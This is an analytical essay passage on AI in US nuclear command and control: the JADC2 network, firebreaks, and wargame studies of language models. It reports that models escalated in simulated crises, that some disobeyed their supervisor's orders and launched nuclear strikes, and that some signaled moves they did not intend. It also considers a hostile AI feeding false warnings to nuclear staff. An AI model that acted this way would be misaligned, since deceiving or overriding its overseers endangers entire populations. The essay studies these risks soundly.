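Even a perfect ban on AI launch decisions would not keep conventional AI systems away from nuclear command, because the Pentagon wants to connect the two. Its Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) effort is meant to let sensors, headquarters and weapons from every service share data. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the strategy divides the work into sensing, making sense of the data, and acting. AI helps most with making sense of the data. The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

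Joining the conventional and nuclear networks could carry a conventional system's mistakes to the people who judge nuclear warnings, though it would not give a targeting program the power to launch missiles. Suppose an AI at a regional headquarters wrongly reports that an enemy is moving its nuclear missiles out of their garrisons. If the networks are separate, someone has to pass the report on, and the nuclear staff can ask what it is based on. On a joined network, the missiles might just appear on the staff's map next to real radar tracks. A hostile AI could then influence a nuclear decision from a system that was not secured to nuclear standards.

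Because of this connection, an attack on a shared network during a conventional war could also interrupt nuclear communications, and leaders might mistake the interruption for the start of a nuclear strike.

It is hard to say how far the integration has gone. In 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring progress on the version of the program that includes allies, which suggests that officials lacked a good measure too. No public source shows which conventional AI systems, if any, now feed NC3. Kimball proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading toward nuclear escalation. These could stop a command fairly well, but false information is harder to block because a warning system has to accept outside reports to work.

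### Language models in crisis games

If AI systems advise leaders in a crisis, it matters what they tend to recommend. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the governments of invented countries. Their choices ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five escalated to a statistically significant degree early in the games, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare.

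Those models are now very old. Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer ones in 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and found that better reasoning did not solve the problem. In some simulations, models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes signaled moves they did not intend to make.

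That 95 percent is not a forecast. The models were playing leaders in a crisis that the designer had built around nuclear escalation, and they may have treated it as a game. No humans played the same crises, so the result can't show that models are more aggressive than people. A model advising a real president would also have different instructions, and the president could ignore its advice.

The experiments give reason to doubt that an AI adviser would be neutral. A model could push toward war without being hostile or hacked, and a hurried president might not notice. A general tendency to escalate also makes hostility harder to detect, since testers who expect some escalation from any model might not be alarmed by a little more.

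### Why nuclear forces can afford to wait

Nuclear organizations change slowly, often for good reasons. Mishra and Reiner note that planners have preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. The reasoning of language models has none of these qualities, which should keep them out of the most sensitive functions for some time. But the official attitude to AI has shifted quickly. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review did not mention AI directly. By 2025 Strategic Command planned to use it to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", while insisting that AI would remain subordinate to people.

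A better reason for optimism is that countries whose submarines can retaliate after an attack gain very little from speed, so the erosion argument fails at its first step. The United States has had such submarines for more than 60 years.

It has nevertheless kept the option of launching on warning, so secure forces are not enough. A government also has to be willing to lose its vulnerable forces, or not to build them. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation. That would do more to protect human judgment than another promise to keep a human in the loop. Pakistan and North Korea would find this much harder because they have no comparable submarine force.
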